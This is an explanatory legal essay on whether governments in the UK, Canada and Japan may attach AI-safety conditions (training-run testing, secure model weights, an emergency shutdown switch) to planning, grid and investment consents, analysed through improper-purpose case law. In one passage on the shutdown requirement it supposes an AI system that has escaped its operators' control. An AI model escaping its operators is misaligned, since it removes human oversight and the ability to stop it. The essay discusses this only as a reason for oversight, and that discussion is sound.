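# Using Planning, Energy and Investment Powers for AI Safety: Improper Purpose and Judicial Review in the UK, Canada and Japan

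## The powers, the AI-safety aims and the legal question

A company needs several official consents to build and run a large data centre. A planning authority must permit the use of the land, and the electricity network operator must agree to connect the site. If the money comes from abroad, a minister may also have power to block the investment or attach conditions to it. Legislatures created these powers to deal with problems such as noise, traffic, overloaded power lines and hostile foreign ownership, mostly before AI safety was a concern.

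Some governments now fear serious harm from advanced AI systems and might want to use the same consents to impose AI-safety requirements, which are duties on data-centre operators or AI developers meant to reduce that harm. Administrative law, which governs what public authorities can do, determines whether they may. The rules differ somewhat between the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan.

### Why a government might use a consent as a lever

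The direct route would be an act about AI, but Britain has not passed one. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) records that the country has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. It does have the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with the voluntary cooperation of their developers. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor action when the institute and the developer disagree about the risks. Most of the leading developers also have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law.

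Governments know rather little about what happens inside those firms, and most of what they know is what the companies have chosen to tell them. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it against well-understood science. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that frontier models are different because developers keep their methods and data secret, university researchers cannot reproduce the largest models, and nobody can reliably predict what a bigger one will be able to do.

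A data centre is easier to regulate because it stands in one place and its owner needs things that only public bodies and regulated networks can provide. *Data centres* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, explains that a site in Britain can wait years for a grid connection. Anyone who can shorten that wait therefore has something valuable to offer. The government already offers faster connections through the voluntary Data Centre Covenant, in return for things like high environmental standards and investment in skills. But its leverage is limited. The briefing also cites a think-tank finding that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States, so a company that dislikes the conditions may well build elsewhere.

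British ministers have lately given themselves a further reason to look at their existing powers. In October 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), promised to "use every power at our disposal" and to legislate wherever necessary. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a frontier-AI law and a legal duty to test models before release. According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, Reynolds feared that such a law could cost Britain its access to the newest models. A government that means both statements has mainly its old powers to work with. (The fear does not go away if the same testing duty arrives as a condition on a planning permission. But the condition would bind only companies that want to build in Britain, and those have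 more to lose by leaving.)

### Statutes, discretion and judicial review

For most purposes a minister or a local council has only the powers that a legislature has granted. An act passed by a legislature is primary legislation. It often lets ministers or a cabinet fill in the detail later through regulations or orders, which lawyers call delegated (or secondary) legislation. The act that grants a power, whether to make regulations or to take a single decision, is the enabling statute.

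British cyber-security law is an example of how delegated legislation works and how it can become hard to update. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of services such as energy, transport and drinking water to protect their computer systems. Ministers made the regulations under an act that gave effect to EU law. Parliament repealed that act with Brexit, and ministers lost their general power to keep the regulations up to date. To add data centres, they had to go back to Parliament with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, the bill would class data centres as essential services and let ministers add further sectors by regulations. Technical details would also be set in regulations, after consultation.

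Enabling statutes usually leave the holder of a power some choice, which lawyers call discretion. A planning act might let an authority grant permission on whatever conditions it thinks fit. Courts confine such discretion to the statutory purpose, the aim for which they find the legislature granted the power. They do so even where the statute's words, taken literally, would let a council demand almost anything. Courts also look at what the authority weighed. A relevant consideration is a matter that the enabling statute requires or allows a decision-maker to take into account. Traffic is one for a planning authority, but the applicant's political opinions are not.

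In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well. A judge may think an emergency shutdown switch is an excellent idea and still hold that the planning authority had no power to demand one. The court must also let a lawful permission for a data centre stand, even if the judge thinks the project is wasteful and badly sited. When the challenger wins, the court can make a quashing order, which deprives the decision of legal effect. The authority then often decides the matter again, and it may reach the same result if it has lawful reasons.

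The rule on improper purpose is short. A public body may use a power only for the purposes for which the legislature granted it. If it uses the power for some other aim, it acts unlawfully, even if the aim is a good one. (The leading British authority is *Padfield*, a House of Lords decision of 1968.)

A government does not break the rule merely by applying a power to something new. Parliament laid the foundations of modern British planning law in 1947, before data centres existed, and planning authorities now decide applications to build them. The difficulty comes with a repurposed power, which a government uses for an aim the legislature did not have in mind when granting it. Even then, the government may win if the court reads the statutory purpose broadly enough to include the new aim, so much of the argument in any real case would be about how broadly to read it.

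Companies that go to court tend to plead everything at once, so it helps to keep improper purpose apart from two other complaints:

- Irrationality concerns the quality of the decision. In British law a decision is irrational if no reasonable authority could have made it. An order to rehearse the emergency shutdown every hour, day and night, would probably qualify, even under a statute about AI safety.
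- Unfairness concerns the procedure. Suppose a minister refuses consent because of a report that the company leaks secrets, and never gives the company a chance to answer it. The minister may have had a proper aim and even the right answer, but the company can still complain.

The difference matters most for what a government can do after it loses in court. It can fix an unfair procedure by running a fair one, and an irrational condition by writing a milder one. An improper purpose is harder to fix because the defect is the government's reason for acting.

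### A hypothetical data centre

Suppose a foreign company wants to build and run an AI data centre, where it would train its own models. The site's capacity, meaning the most power it can draw, would be 300 megawatts (MW), roughly what a million British homes use on average. Clark and colleagues put the total capacity of British data centres at about 2,000 MW, so this site would add about 15 per cent. It could hold on the order of 100,000 of the specialised chips that AI developers use.

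A model of this kind is a neural network, a long series of simple mathematical operations that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The model's weights are the numbers that determine what those operations do, and no programmer writes them. In a training run, thousands of chips process enormous amounts of data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the weights by trial and error until the outputs improve. Hadfield contrasts the result with ordinary software, such as an aircraft's autopilot, where engineers can trace a failure back to code that a person wrote. Engineers cannot do this with a large model, so they learn much of what it can do only by testing it.

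In return for its consent, the government wants three things from the company.

(a) *Notice and independent testing of the largest training runs.* The company would tell the government before starting a run above a certain size and let outside experts test the finished model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The notice could draw on the national register of models that Hadfield and two colleagues proposed in 2023. Developers would tell the register's operator how much computing power and what data they had used for a model, how many weights it had, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of.

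Investment clearance looks like the most natural place for this requirement, since a minister who screens a foreign investor for security risks has a reason to ask what the investor will do with the site. Electricity network engineers have a narrower interest. Large training runs can make a site's demand for power swing sharply, and the engineers would like to know when to expect that, but this has nothing to do with what the model can do. A government could also try to write the requirement into a planning permission, although testing a model has very little to do with the use of land.

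(b) *Secure storage of model weights.* Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Secure storage would mean encryption, access for only a few people, limits on how much data can leave the site, and guards and locks on the building. Investment clearance again seems the best fit, because theft by a hostile state is a familiar security concern. Planning permission could require physical measures such as fences and controlled entrances, but perhaps nothing more. A grid connection seems unrelated to secure storage, unless the government simply uses it to reward good behaviour.

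(c) *A working emergency shutdown.* The operator would have to be able to stop the machines within minutes, by a method that software running on them could not block, and to prove this in regular drills. The grid connection is especially relevant here because the sudden loss of a 300 MW load can disturb the whole electricity system, so the network operator has its own reasons to care how such a site disconnects. Planning permission might cover the shutdown switch as on-site safety equipment, and investment clearance might cover it as a security measure.

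The switch would stop only the machines in this building, and a copy of the model elsewhere would keep running. Under the registration scheme Hadfield describes, the government could suspend a model's registration, and commercial buyers would then have to stop using it wherever it ran. No planning or electricity authority has a comparable power.

The shutdown requirement also illustrates the legal problem. One government might demand the switch to protect the grid, and another might demand it in the same words to stop an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. The first government would probably be using an electricity power for its statutory purpose, but the second might not be.

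The government could show a court that its aims were serious. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of independent checks on safety claims, enforceable containment, statutory powers to access models and a power to stop deployment. The list has no separate entry for secure storage of weights, though containment is close to it. But the company's lawyers would cite the same list to argue that, if Parliament has not yet granted powers to do these things, ministers cannot find them in statutes about land and electricity.

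### The law in late 2026

None of the three countries appears to have a statute in force that imposes binding safety duties specifically on frontier AI developers. Britain's closest equivalent is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still passing between the two Houses at the start of December, with a Lords stage due on the 7th, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported. The government tabled an AI amendment to the bill on 19 October. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment could bring foreign developers within the bill as critical suppliers. Regulations and consultation would still have to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Canada's earlier attempt, the Artificial Intelligence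 and Data Act, died in Parliament in January 2025. Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would require companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly, as Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*. That could cover some frontier developers as chatbot providers, but not their training runs. In mid-September the AI minister was still describing a regulator "with teeth" as a future body, Nichols (2026) reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*. Japan has an AI statute, the AI Promotion Act of 2025. As passed by Japan's parliament, the act calls on businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets the state investigate and advise, but it contains no penalties and no duty to test a model, guard its weights or be able to shut it down.

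## How courts decide what a power is for

Without an AI statute, a government that attached an AI-safety requirement to a planning permission or a grid connection would have to defend it under an older act. A court would first have to decide what that act was for, and many acts do not state their purpose. British judges developed much of their present method for deciding this in Padfield v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (1968), a dispute about milk prices.

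### Padfield and the milk farmers

From 1933, dairy farmers in England and Wales had to sell their milk to a Milk Marketing Board, most of whose members they elected. The Board paid one price in each of eleven regions. Farmers in the South East, close to London, got the highest price because their milk cost least to transport, but they got only 1.19 old pence a gallon more than farmers in the Far West. That gap dated from the Second World War. Transport had since become much more expensive, and the south-eastern farmers thought the gap should be about three and a half pence. The Board had a fixed sum to spend each year, so paying them more would have meant paying other regions less, and the other regions had most of the votes. The south-eastern representative raised the matter at Board meetings fifteen times without success.

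The farmers then turned to section 19 of the Agricultural Marketing Act 1958, under which a committee of investigation would consider a complaint about a marketing scheme "if the Minister in any case so directs". If the committee found that the Board was acting against the complainants' interests and the public interest, the minister could overrule the Board, but did not have to. In January 1965 the farmers asked him to refer their complaint. He refused. His officials wrote that the complaint raised wide issues affecting other regions, that the industry should settle it through the Board's own democratic machinery, and that the minister had an "unfettered discretion" in any case. In 1964 an official had also warned the farmers that people would expect the minister to act if the committee upheld their complaint.

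The farmers won in the Divisional Court, lost in the Court of Appeal, and won by four to one in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court (*R v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries ex p. Padfield*, 1968).

Lord Reid, who gave the leading speech, rejected the government's argument that the section must either require the minister to refer every complaint or let him refuse any complaint he liked. The minister had some discretion, since he could turn away a frivolous complaint or one that the committee had already rejected. But Parliament must have granted that discretion to promote "the policy and objects of the Act", which the court had to determine, as a question of law, by reading the act as a whole. A minister who used the discretion to frustrate them acted unlawfully, whether he had misread the act or had some other reason.

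Lord Reid then looked for the policy. When Parliament first passed these provisions in 1931, it seldom forced people to sell their goods on terms they disliked. Anyone could foresee that a majority of producers might use such a scheme against consumers or against a minority of their own number. Section 19 was one of the safeguards. Once he had identified that purpose, the minister's reasons did not last long:

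- The complaint raised wide issues, but section 19 allowed the minister to amend a scheme or even revoke it, so Parliament had clearly expected wide issues.
- The industry governed itself, but the farmers were complaining about how it did so.
- If the minister merely wanted to avoid an embarrassing report, that was "plainly a bad reason".

A minister also could not protect himself by giving no reasons, since a court could then infer from the circumstances that he had no good ones. The minister had added the word "unfettered" himself, and Lord Upjohn doubted that it would have made any difference even if Parliament had put it in the act. His doubt is relevant to modern powers to impose whatever conditions an authority "thinks fit".

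Lord Morris accepted the same legal principles but dissented. He pointed out that elsewhere in the act Parliament had written "shall" when it wanted to oblige the minister to do something, such as publish the committee's conclusions, but here it had used the language of choice. In his view, the scheme let the industry govern itself. The Board had decided on prices deliberately and in good faith, everyone in the trade knew the arguments, and a minister could sensibly choose not to overrule it and answer to Parliament for that choice. Lord Morris also read the letters more favourably, taking the remark about wide issues to mean only that nobody could change one region's price without reopening all the others.

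Both sides could point to a purpose in the act. Lord Morris began with the scheme as a whole, which was about self-government, while the majority of the judges began with the section that limited self-government. Their reading seems better, because a safeguard against the majority of producers is of little use if a minister can withhold it on the ground that the majority should decide.

The House of Lords ordered the minister only to reconsider the complaint according to law, not to refer it. He did refer it, and the committee found for the farmers. He then declined to act on its report, so the farmers got no more money for their milk. Lord Reid had said expressly that a minister who thought other public interests weighed more heavily would be free, and indeed bound, to decline.

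### Finding a purpose that Parliament did not state

In *Padfield* the structure of the act helped the judges a good deal. A rent case from 2000, which lawyers call *Spath Holme* after the landlord that brought it, was harder because Parliament had granted a very broad power without indicating when ministers should use it. Estates Gazette's *R v Secretary of State for the Environment, Transport and the Regions* contains the speeches in the case.

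Section 31 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 allowed ministers to make orders restricting rent increases for dwellings. Some older tenancies had "fair rents", which officials set by taking the market rent and removing the effect of housing shortages. Officials in London and the North West had set these rents far too low, in places at about half the market level. In the 1990s the Court of Appeal clarified how to calculate fair rents, and some tenants suddenly faced very steep increases. Ministers used section 31 to cap the increases. A registered rent could rise by no more than inflation plus 7.5 percentage points at the first review after the cap came in, and by no more than inflation plus 5 points at later reviews.

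Spath Holme Ltd, which owned a block of twelve flats, objected that ministers were using an anti-inflation power for something else. The power's history supported this. Section 31 repeated a section of a 1975 housing act, which had replaced a power in the Counter-Inflation Act 1973. That power had replaced one from 1972. In 1999 nobody was trying to bring down national inflation. The Court of Appeal agreed with the landlord and quashed the order. The minister Nick Raynsford told MPs that the ruling would probably increase the rents concerned significantly (Hansard, 2000). The House of Lords then unanimously restored the cap.

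The speeches show where judges look for a power's purpose. The judges began with the words of the section, which were broad and did not mention inflation. The note in the margin described a "reserve power", which meant ministers were not supposed to use it routinely, but did not show what the power was for. The neighbouring sections dealt with rent books, repairs and the landlord's name and address, and nearly all of them protected tenants.

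Lord Bingham, who gave the leading speech, was still uneasy about such a broad power and went back to the 1975 act. He accepted that ministers could have used the power against inflation, but gave four reasons for thinking it was not limited to that purpose. First, the 1975 act contained a range of housing measures, and its long title, the formal description at the head of an act, did not mention inflation. Second, the powers of 1972 and 1973 expired after a set period, while the 1975 power did not. Third, if Parliament had wanted to limit the power to inflation, it would probably have said so. Fourth, the 1975 section was new law and did more than tidy up an older provision. Lord Hope added that the anti-inflation acts had covered the whole United Kingdom, as one would expect, since inflation affects the whole country. The 1975 act covered only England and Wales, which suggested that it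 was concerned with housing policy.

The landlord's lawyers also relied on two presumptions. Courts read a power narrowly if it lets ministers alter acts of Parliament, as section 31 did, and they are slow to find that Parliament meant to take property without compensation. Lord Bingham accepted both but said that they help only where the meaning is in real doubt. (A power to restrict rents can hardly work without costing landlords some rent.)

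The use of ministers' statements to Parliament about the bill was more contentious. Since *Pepper v Hart*, a 1992 tax case, British courts have been able to consult such statements if the act is ambiguous and the minister's statement was clear. In *Spath Holme* both sides found statements that supported their case. Lord Bingham thought that a statement about the scope of a power should count only if a minister had categorically assured Parliament that the government would not use the power in a given situation, which he considered unlikely. Lord Hope agreed, and objected in principle to letting ministers define the purpose of their own powers through policy speeches. Lord Cooke was more willing to consult ministers' statements. Some linked the power to inflation, but one minister had said that the government could not foresee when it might need the power, and Lord Cooke took this as support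 for the wider reading.

Lord Nicholls explained that the "intention of Parliament" is the intention a court reasonably attributes to Parliament from the language of the act, whatever individual members privately intended or understood. A government relying on an old statute therefore need not show that anyone in 1947 or 1975 had its current problem in mind, but it must show that the words, read in context, cover that problem.

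### The Pergau Dam case

Even when Parliament writes a purpose into an Act, courts may read it more narrowly than a minister expects. The Overseas Development and Co-operation Act 1980 allowed the foreign secretary to give aid for the purpose of promoting another country's development, maintaining its economy or improving its people's welfare. In 1991 the foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, approved support for a hydroelectric dam on the Pergau river in Malaysia. The support would eventually cost Britain about £234 million. His aid officials had advised against it because Malaysia could get the same electricity more cheaply in other ways. But Britain had already made Malaysia an offer, and Hurd thought withdrawing it would damage relations between the two countries.

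A campaign group, the World Development Movement, challenged the decision in court and won in 1994. The High Court held that the project was so uneconomic that the aid was not for development within the meaning of the act. It reasoned that Parliament had meant sound development, and could have been expected to say so if it had wanted ministers to pay for unsound projects.

The word "sound" does not appear in the section. A dam that produces electricity does promote development in an ordinary sense, and one might think that value for money was the minister's business. That is why the case sits awkwardly with the distinction between improper purpose and irrationality. The judges did not say that no reasonable minister could have approved the dam. Hurd's diplomatic reasons may even have been rather good ones. But they were reasons of a kind for which Parliament had not granted this money, and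 once the economic case collapsed there was little else to bring the dam within the act. (Courts have separate rules for a minister who has both a proper and an improper aim.)

A government could face the same problem with an AI-safety requirement. Suppose a minister had a power to impose conditions "for the purpose of protecting public safety", and the government's own engineers advised that a particular shutdown switch would not work. The minister might want to require the switch anyway, to reassure voters or to please an ally. A court might still find the requirement unlawful, even if the minister cited the statutory purpose.

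### The pensions case of 2020

The judges in the Pergau case had a stated purpose and had to decide how much it required. Twenty-six years later, the UK Supreme Court had to infer a purpose from language about pension schemes, and it split three to two. *R (on the application of Palestine Solidarity Campaign Ltd and another)* (2020) is the court's own summary of the decision.

Local authorities in England and Wales run pension funds for about five million current and former employees. Under the Public Service Pensions Act 2013, ministers could make regulations providing for guidance on the "administration and management" of the pension scheme. Regulations made in 2016 required each authority to write an investment strategy that followed this guidance and included its policy on how it took social, environmental and corporate governance considerations into account. In the guidance, which was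 therefore binding, the secretary of state barred authorities from using their pension policies for boycotts of foreign nations or British defence industries, unless the government had imposed formal sanctions, and from pursuing policies contrary to British foreign or defence policy.

Lord Wilson, for the majority, thought the words "administration", "management", "strategy" and "how" all pointed towards the procedures and strategy that authorities should adopt. Under two undisputed tests in the guidance, an authority could make or avoid an investment for ethical reasons only if this did not risk significant financial harm to the fund and there was good reason to think the members would support it. The secretary of state was also forbidding choices that passed both tests, to enforce the government's foreign and defence policies. Lord Wilson wrote that "HOW does not include WHAT", so ministers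 could direct how authorities approached ethical investment but not which investments they must avoid.

He also thought that the secretary of state had misunderstood whose money it was. The funds represented the employees' money, and the authorities behaved much like trustees, with duties to the members. Lady Hale agreed with him. Lord Carnwath reached the same result by stressing the authorities' trustee-like responsibility, which ministers could not override with their own policies.

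Lady Arden and Lord Sales, in a joint dissent, started from the wider aims of the 2013 act, which put into effect the Hutton report on reforming public service pensions. They thought Parliament wanted the schemes to run smoothly, be well governed and reflect the public interest. In their view, the act did not confine guidance to procedure, and guidance on management could define the secretary of state's own role in investment.

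On their reading the prohibition was also quite modest, because it applied only when an authority acted on non-financial grounds to pursue a boycott or disinvestment campaign against a foreign country. The government had serious reasons for concern that such campaigns might undermine foreign policy or trade and encourage racist behaviour. Relations with other countries belong to central government, and people abroad could easily take a British public pension scheme to be acting for the British state. A council that used its fund to punish a foreign country was therefore arguably engaging in diplomacy rather than managing pensions. On this view, guidance that kept councils out of diplomacy was guidance about managing a public pension scheme properly.

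The two judges added that an act can have several purposes at once. A legislature that sets out to fix one problem may well deal with related problems on the way. Lord Bingham had used the same idea in *Spath Holme* to reject the claim that inflation was the only concern. (Lord Sales knew that case well. As Philip Sales he had been one of the barristers who won it for the ministers.)

A weakness in the majority's reasoning is that the line between how authorities invest and what they invest in is not very firm. Under the undisputed financial test, ministers may forbid ethical choices that would seriously damage the fund, so they already have some control over the choices themselves. The purpose of each rule probably explains the result better. The financial test and the test of members' support both protect the people whose pensions are at stake, while the boycott ban protected the government's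 foreign policy, as the secretary of state's own evidence had made clear. But this explanation works only if the point of the act is to protect pensioners' interests, and the judges disagreed about that.

### The level of generality

A court can describe the same power in more or less general terms, and every description may be true. Lawyers sometimes call this the problem of the level of generality. A planning authority controls where buildings go. It also protects neighbours from harmful uses of land and, in a loose sense, promotes the public good. A requirement to test an AI model fails under the first description, might be arguable under the second, and would pass easily under the third.

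Courts cannot automatically choose the most general description of a power's purpose, because then no minister with decent motives would ever exceed the power. They also cannot insist on the most specific one, because then planners could not deal with anything new, including data centres. In *Spath Holme*, Lord Cooke explained that no such power is unlimited, so the choice was between two limited powers, one to keep things fair between landlords and tenants and the other to fight inflation.

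The three decisions suggest, without giving a formula, that a court is likelier to accept a new aim when it is closely related to the existing ones. In *Spath Holme* the new aim of protecting tenants had more in common with the rest of the act than the old aim of fighting inflation did. In the pensions case the new aim came from foreign and defence policy, which had little to do with the rest of the scheme, and the government pursued it with other people's savings. In the Pergau case Hurd pursued a diplomatic aim under an act about development. Novelty alone does not count for much. AI safety could look like the boycott ban in the pensions case, as one department's policy pursued through another department's statute, unless the government can connect it to a harm that the older act already covers.

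### Do judges invent the purpose?

A critic could say that judges are making much of this up. Parliament grants a power in broad words, a minister uses it, and a court then finds a narrower purpose that nobody wrote down. The critic could easily point to the Pergau case, where the court added a word, and to the pensions case, where so many judges read the same materials and disagreed. The UK Human Rights Blog's *How to divine statutory purpose* (2020), a barrister's commentary on the pensions ruling, reports that the High Court judge and three members of the Supreme Court found the guidance unlawful, while three judges in the Court of Appeal and two in the Supreme Court found it lawful. The guidance was therefore ruled unlawful even though five of the nine judges had found it lawful. The commentary describes both sides searching a Law Commission report, consultation papers and a procurement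 notice for passages that supported their view.

Some American judges have responded to similar worries by no longer looking for a law's purpose. Sales (2025), a speech by Lord Sales, traces the American turn since the 1980s towards textualism, the view that a law has the plain and ordinary meaning of its words. Textualists reject the idea of legislative intent and do not consult outside materials. British judges have not followed them. Rose (2024), a speech by Lady Rose of the Supreme Court, notes that recent judgments stress the need for a purposive approach.

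The British reply is that if a section gives a bare power to impose conditions and states no purpose, a court that refused to look for one would leave the minister to decide how far the power went. Lord Hope said in *Spath Holme* that ministers may ask Parliament for powers, but only Parliament can decide their extent and purpose. Judges also sometimes choose the broader reading, as they did in that case, to the tenants' benefit. If a court gets the purpose wrong, Parliament can correct it with a new act, as it did after the pensions ruling.

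This reply shows that courts have to find some purpose and that their mistakes need not be permanent, but it does not show that anyone can predict which purpose they will find. The UK Human Rights Blog suggests that Parliament could help by stating purposes at the start of an act, somewhat as EU laws do in their recitals, though it concedes that recitals can be useless when they run on for pages. British drafters do not usually state purposes this way, as the two dissenting judges pointed out. A government that uses an old power for AI safety therefore takes on a fair amount of legal risk, even with good lawyers.

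### One clause, two purposes

A hypothetical act provides that "the Secretary of State may consent to the connection of a large electrical load on such conditions as the Secretary of State thinks fit." The act does not state its purpose. The company with the 300 MW data centre applies for consent, and the minister wants to impose all three AI-safety requirements: notice and testing of large training runs, secure storage of model weights, and an emergency shutdown.

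On a narrow reading, the clause exists to keep the electricity system stable. The minister could then ask for notice of training runs that make demand swing sharply, but only for the details that matter to the network, such as the timing and size of the swings. He could not require tests of whether the finished model helps with biological weapons, or secure storage of the weights, since stealing a copy of them does not affect the grid. The shutdown switch is more likely to be allowed, though perhaps not in the form he wants. Network engineers would prefer a site of this size to reduce its demand in stages, to avoid disturbing the grid, while a minister worried about a dangerous model would rather cut all of it at once. Insisting on that against the engineers' advice would weaken his case under the narrow purpose.

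On a broad reading, the clause exists to protect the public from dangers that large users of electricity create, and all three requirements may fall within that purpose. The minister would still need evidence of the danger, and the company could argue that a particular condition was irrational, but it would find it much harder to argue that he had used the power for a purpose the clause does not cover.

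A court might also take a middle view and hold that the clause covers dangers from operating the equipment on the site. That reading would probably allow the shutdown switch requirement, but probably not the secure storage requirement, because the harm from stolen weights would come from machines elsewhere. The result for testing would depend on whether the danger arises during training or only after customers start to use the model.

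A court would look at the rest of the act to decide which reading is right, because the clause alone does not settle it and "thinks fit" does not help, for the reason Lord Upjohn gave. The narrow reading would be hard to resist if the act's long title referred to the reliability of electricity supplies, the minister had to consult only the network operator, and a panel of electrical engineers heard appeals. The broad reading of the same clause would be quite plausible if the long title referred to the regulation of large industrial sites, the next section required emergency plans for people living nearby, and the minister had to consult the health and safety regulator. Even then, the government could lose if the minister who took the bill through Parliament had given a categorical assurance that nobody would use the power to control what customers did with their computers.

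## How courts establish the real purpose, and what follows

Suppose the court reads that connection clause narrowly, as a power to keep the electricity system stable. The minister says he demanded the emergency shutdown switch for that reason. The company says he was worried about a dangerous model and used the engineers' arguments to justify the demand. The judge has to decide the minister's real purpose, which is mostly a question of fact, and the minister may well have had both purposes.

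### Proving the purpose

In 1988 Malcolm Halls and his father, council tenants in Essex, used their statutory right to buy their house from Braintree District Council. They paid £20,000 for a house worth £50,000. The deed contained a covenant, a binding promise to use the property only as a single private dwelling. In 1995 the council, as planning authority, gave Halls permission to build a second house in the garden. As the former owner, it then wanted 90 per cent of the plot's value in return for releasing him from the covenant. The Court of Appeal found for Halls (*R v Braintree District Council, ex parte Halls*, Estates Gazette).

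The council had some respectable reasons for the covenant. Its lawyers argued that without it, valuers would have put a higher price on the houses and fewer tenants could have bought them. But when Halls's solicitors had asked in 1996 why the council had imposed the covenant, the council had replied that it did so on every sale "in order to realise any future development value". Lord Justice Laws thought this reply settled the facts. The purpose of the right-to-buy legislation was to give tenants the ordinary benefits of owning a home, including any rise in its value, so the council had acted for an improper purpose.

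In his formulation, a court asks what the decision-maker's purpose was in the particular case, and whether that purpose was "calculated to promote the policy of the Act". The council could not defend the covenant by arguing that it might lawfully have imposed the same one for another reason. A minister therefore cannot save a grid condition merely by showing that an engineer would have supported it.

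Claimants seldom receive such a helpful letter. They usually have to infer the purpose from the official reasons, minutes, briefing papers and the minister's public statements, or from the circumstances. *Judicial Review of Improper Purposes and Irrelevant Considerations* (*Cambridge Law Journal*, 1976) cites an Australian case in which a council compulsorily bought whole plots for a road that would barely touch them. A condition that required much more than the network needed would raise the same suspicion that the stated purpose was not the real one. So would a minister's decision to demand a switch from a data centre but not from an aluminium smelter that used as much power.

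Ministers' speeches carry more weight here than when a court is looking for Parliament's purpose, because ministers have direct knowledge of their own reasons. The company would certainly cite the AI minister's promise to use every available power, but on its own the promise would not prove much, because it did not concern any particular site. An email in which AI officials asked their energy colleagues to find a reason for the switch would be far more damaging.

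The company might see such an email because of the duty of candour. Judicial review normally proceeds on written evidence, with little cross-examination and no automatic exchange of documents. Public authorities must instead explain fully and accurately how they reached the decision, including the facts that hurt their case. The court can also order them to disclose particular documents. In litigation that ended in 2022, the Home Office at first denied having a blanket policy of seizing phones from migrants who arrived by small boat, although it did have one. The High Court held that it had broken its duty of candour.

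The claimant has to prove the improper purpose. In *Regina v Governor of Brixton Prison, ex parte Soblen* (1963), the home secretary had ordered the deportation of Soblen, whom an American court had convicted of spying. Espionage was not an extraditable offence, and Soblen argued that the deportation was an extradition in disguise. Lord Denning agreed that a minister acts unlawfully if he claims an authorised purpose but pursues another. Soblen could not prove that the home secretary had done this, so the order stood. Since *Padfield*, however, a court may infer that a minister who gives no reasons had no good ones.

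### Three tests for mixed purposes

Much of the older law comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Mayor and Corporation of Westminster v. London and North-Western Railway Co* (1905), a dispute about public lavatories. Westminster's local authority had power to build lavatories under the street, but no power to build pedestrian subways. It built lavatories under Parliament Street with an entrance on each side of the road, joined by a ten-foot-wide passage that people could also use to cross. The railway company, which owned the buildings on one side, argued that the authority's real purpose was to build a subway.

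The chairman of the works committee swore that the lavatories were the "primary object". The trial judge believed him, but the Court of Appeal did not, mainly because of two letters by officials. Nobody had asked the chairman about those letters in court, and the House of Lords restored the trial judge's finding. Lord Macnaghten said the company had to show that the lavatories were a pretence, and that it was not enough that the authority had foreseen people using the passage to cross.

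Lawyers often cite the case for the dominant-purpose test, under which a decision is lawful if its main purpose was proper. Lord James, who dissented, looked instead at what the second purpose had added. He thought it had made the passage four feet wider, and that the authority had no power to take land and ratepayers' money for those four feet.

Under the material-influence test, a decision is unlawful if an improper purpose played a significant part in it, even if another purpose mattered more. Mr Justice Glidewell used this test in *Regina v Inner London Education Authority, ex parte Westminster City Council*, which the law reports published in 1986. The education authority could spend money on informing the public about local government. It hired an advertising agency for a campaign against the government's limits on council spending. The judge found that the authority wanted both to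 inform people and to persuade them, that it had no power to pay for persuasion, and that the wish to persuade had materially influenced the decision. (He also thought persuasion might have been the main purpose, so the authority could have lost under either test.)

A New Zealand case is a closer parallel to the AI problem. Crown Law's *Q18*, part of the government's legal guidance for officials, describes a minister who had special powers to help Canterbury recover from an earthquake. He used them to change regional plans, partly for recovery and partly to settle older arguments about urban boundaries and airport noise. The High Court set the changes aside in 2012.

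Judges can also ask whether the authority would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. Lord Sumption preferred this test in *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), a company law case in the UK Supreme Court. JKX's directors could suspend the votes of shareholders who failed to answer questions about their holdings. They did this to two suspected corporate raiders, chiefly to win the votes at a forthcoming meeting. Lord Sumption thought it impractical to rank the directors' motives by strength. If they would never have acted without the improper purpose, he saw no sense in upholding the decision merely because they also had some proper ones.

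Only one of the other four judges joined him on this, and he himself said that public law may be stricter than company law. He referred to a 2012 pensions appeal, *FDA and Others, Regina (on The Application of) v Secretary of State*, in which Lord Neuberger said that a legally irrelevant factor normally makes a decision liable to be invalid unless the factor played no significant part in it. In exceptional cases, a court may still uphold the decision if the decision-maker would clearly have reached the same conclusion without that factor.

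Lord Neuberger's two steps concerned irrelevant factors, but they also seem to be the safest guide to mixed purposes. However, the dominant-purpose test has not disappeared. Weightmans' *An improper purpose*, a law firm's commentary, describes a 2014 case in which the judge still asked about the "sole or dominant purpose". It also quotes Lord Justice Rose's analysis, which it calls "useful, if bewildering", from the litigation over Westminster council's sale of council homes in marginal wards. Rose tried to combine the approaches. He said that a decision with a proper dominant purpose was lawful unless the improper purpose was also a major one.

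### A grid decision made 70 per cent for supply

The minister imposes the shutdown switch on the 300 megawatt data centre. Suppose the evidence somehow shows that concern about the electricity supply made up 70 per cent of his reasons and AI safety 30 per cent. Suppose also that the court has held that AI safety lies outside the statutory purpose. (If it lies inside, both purposes are proper and the company has no complaint of this kind.)

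The condition passes the dominant-purpose test because supply was clearly the main reason for it, but it fails the material-influence test because 30 per cent is too large to be insignificant.

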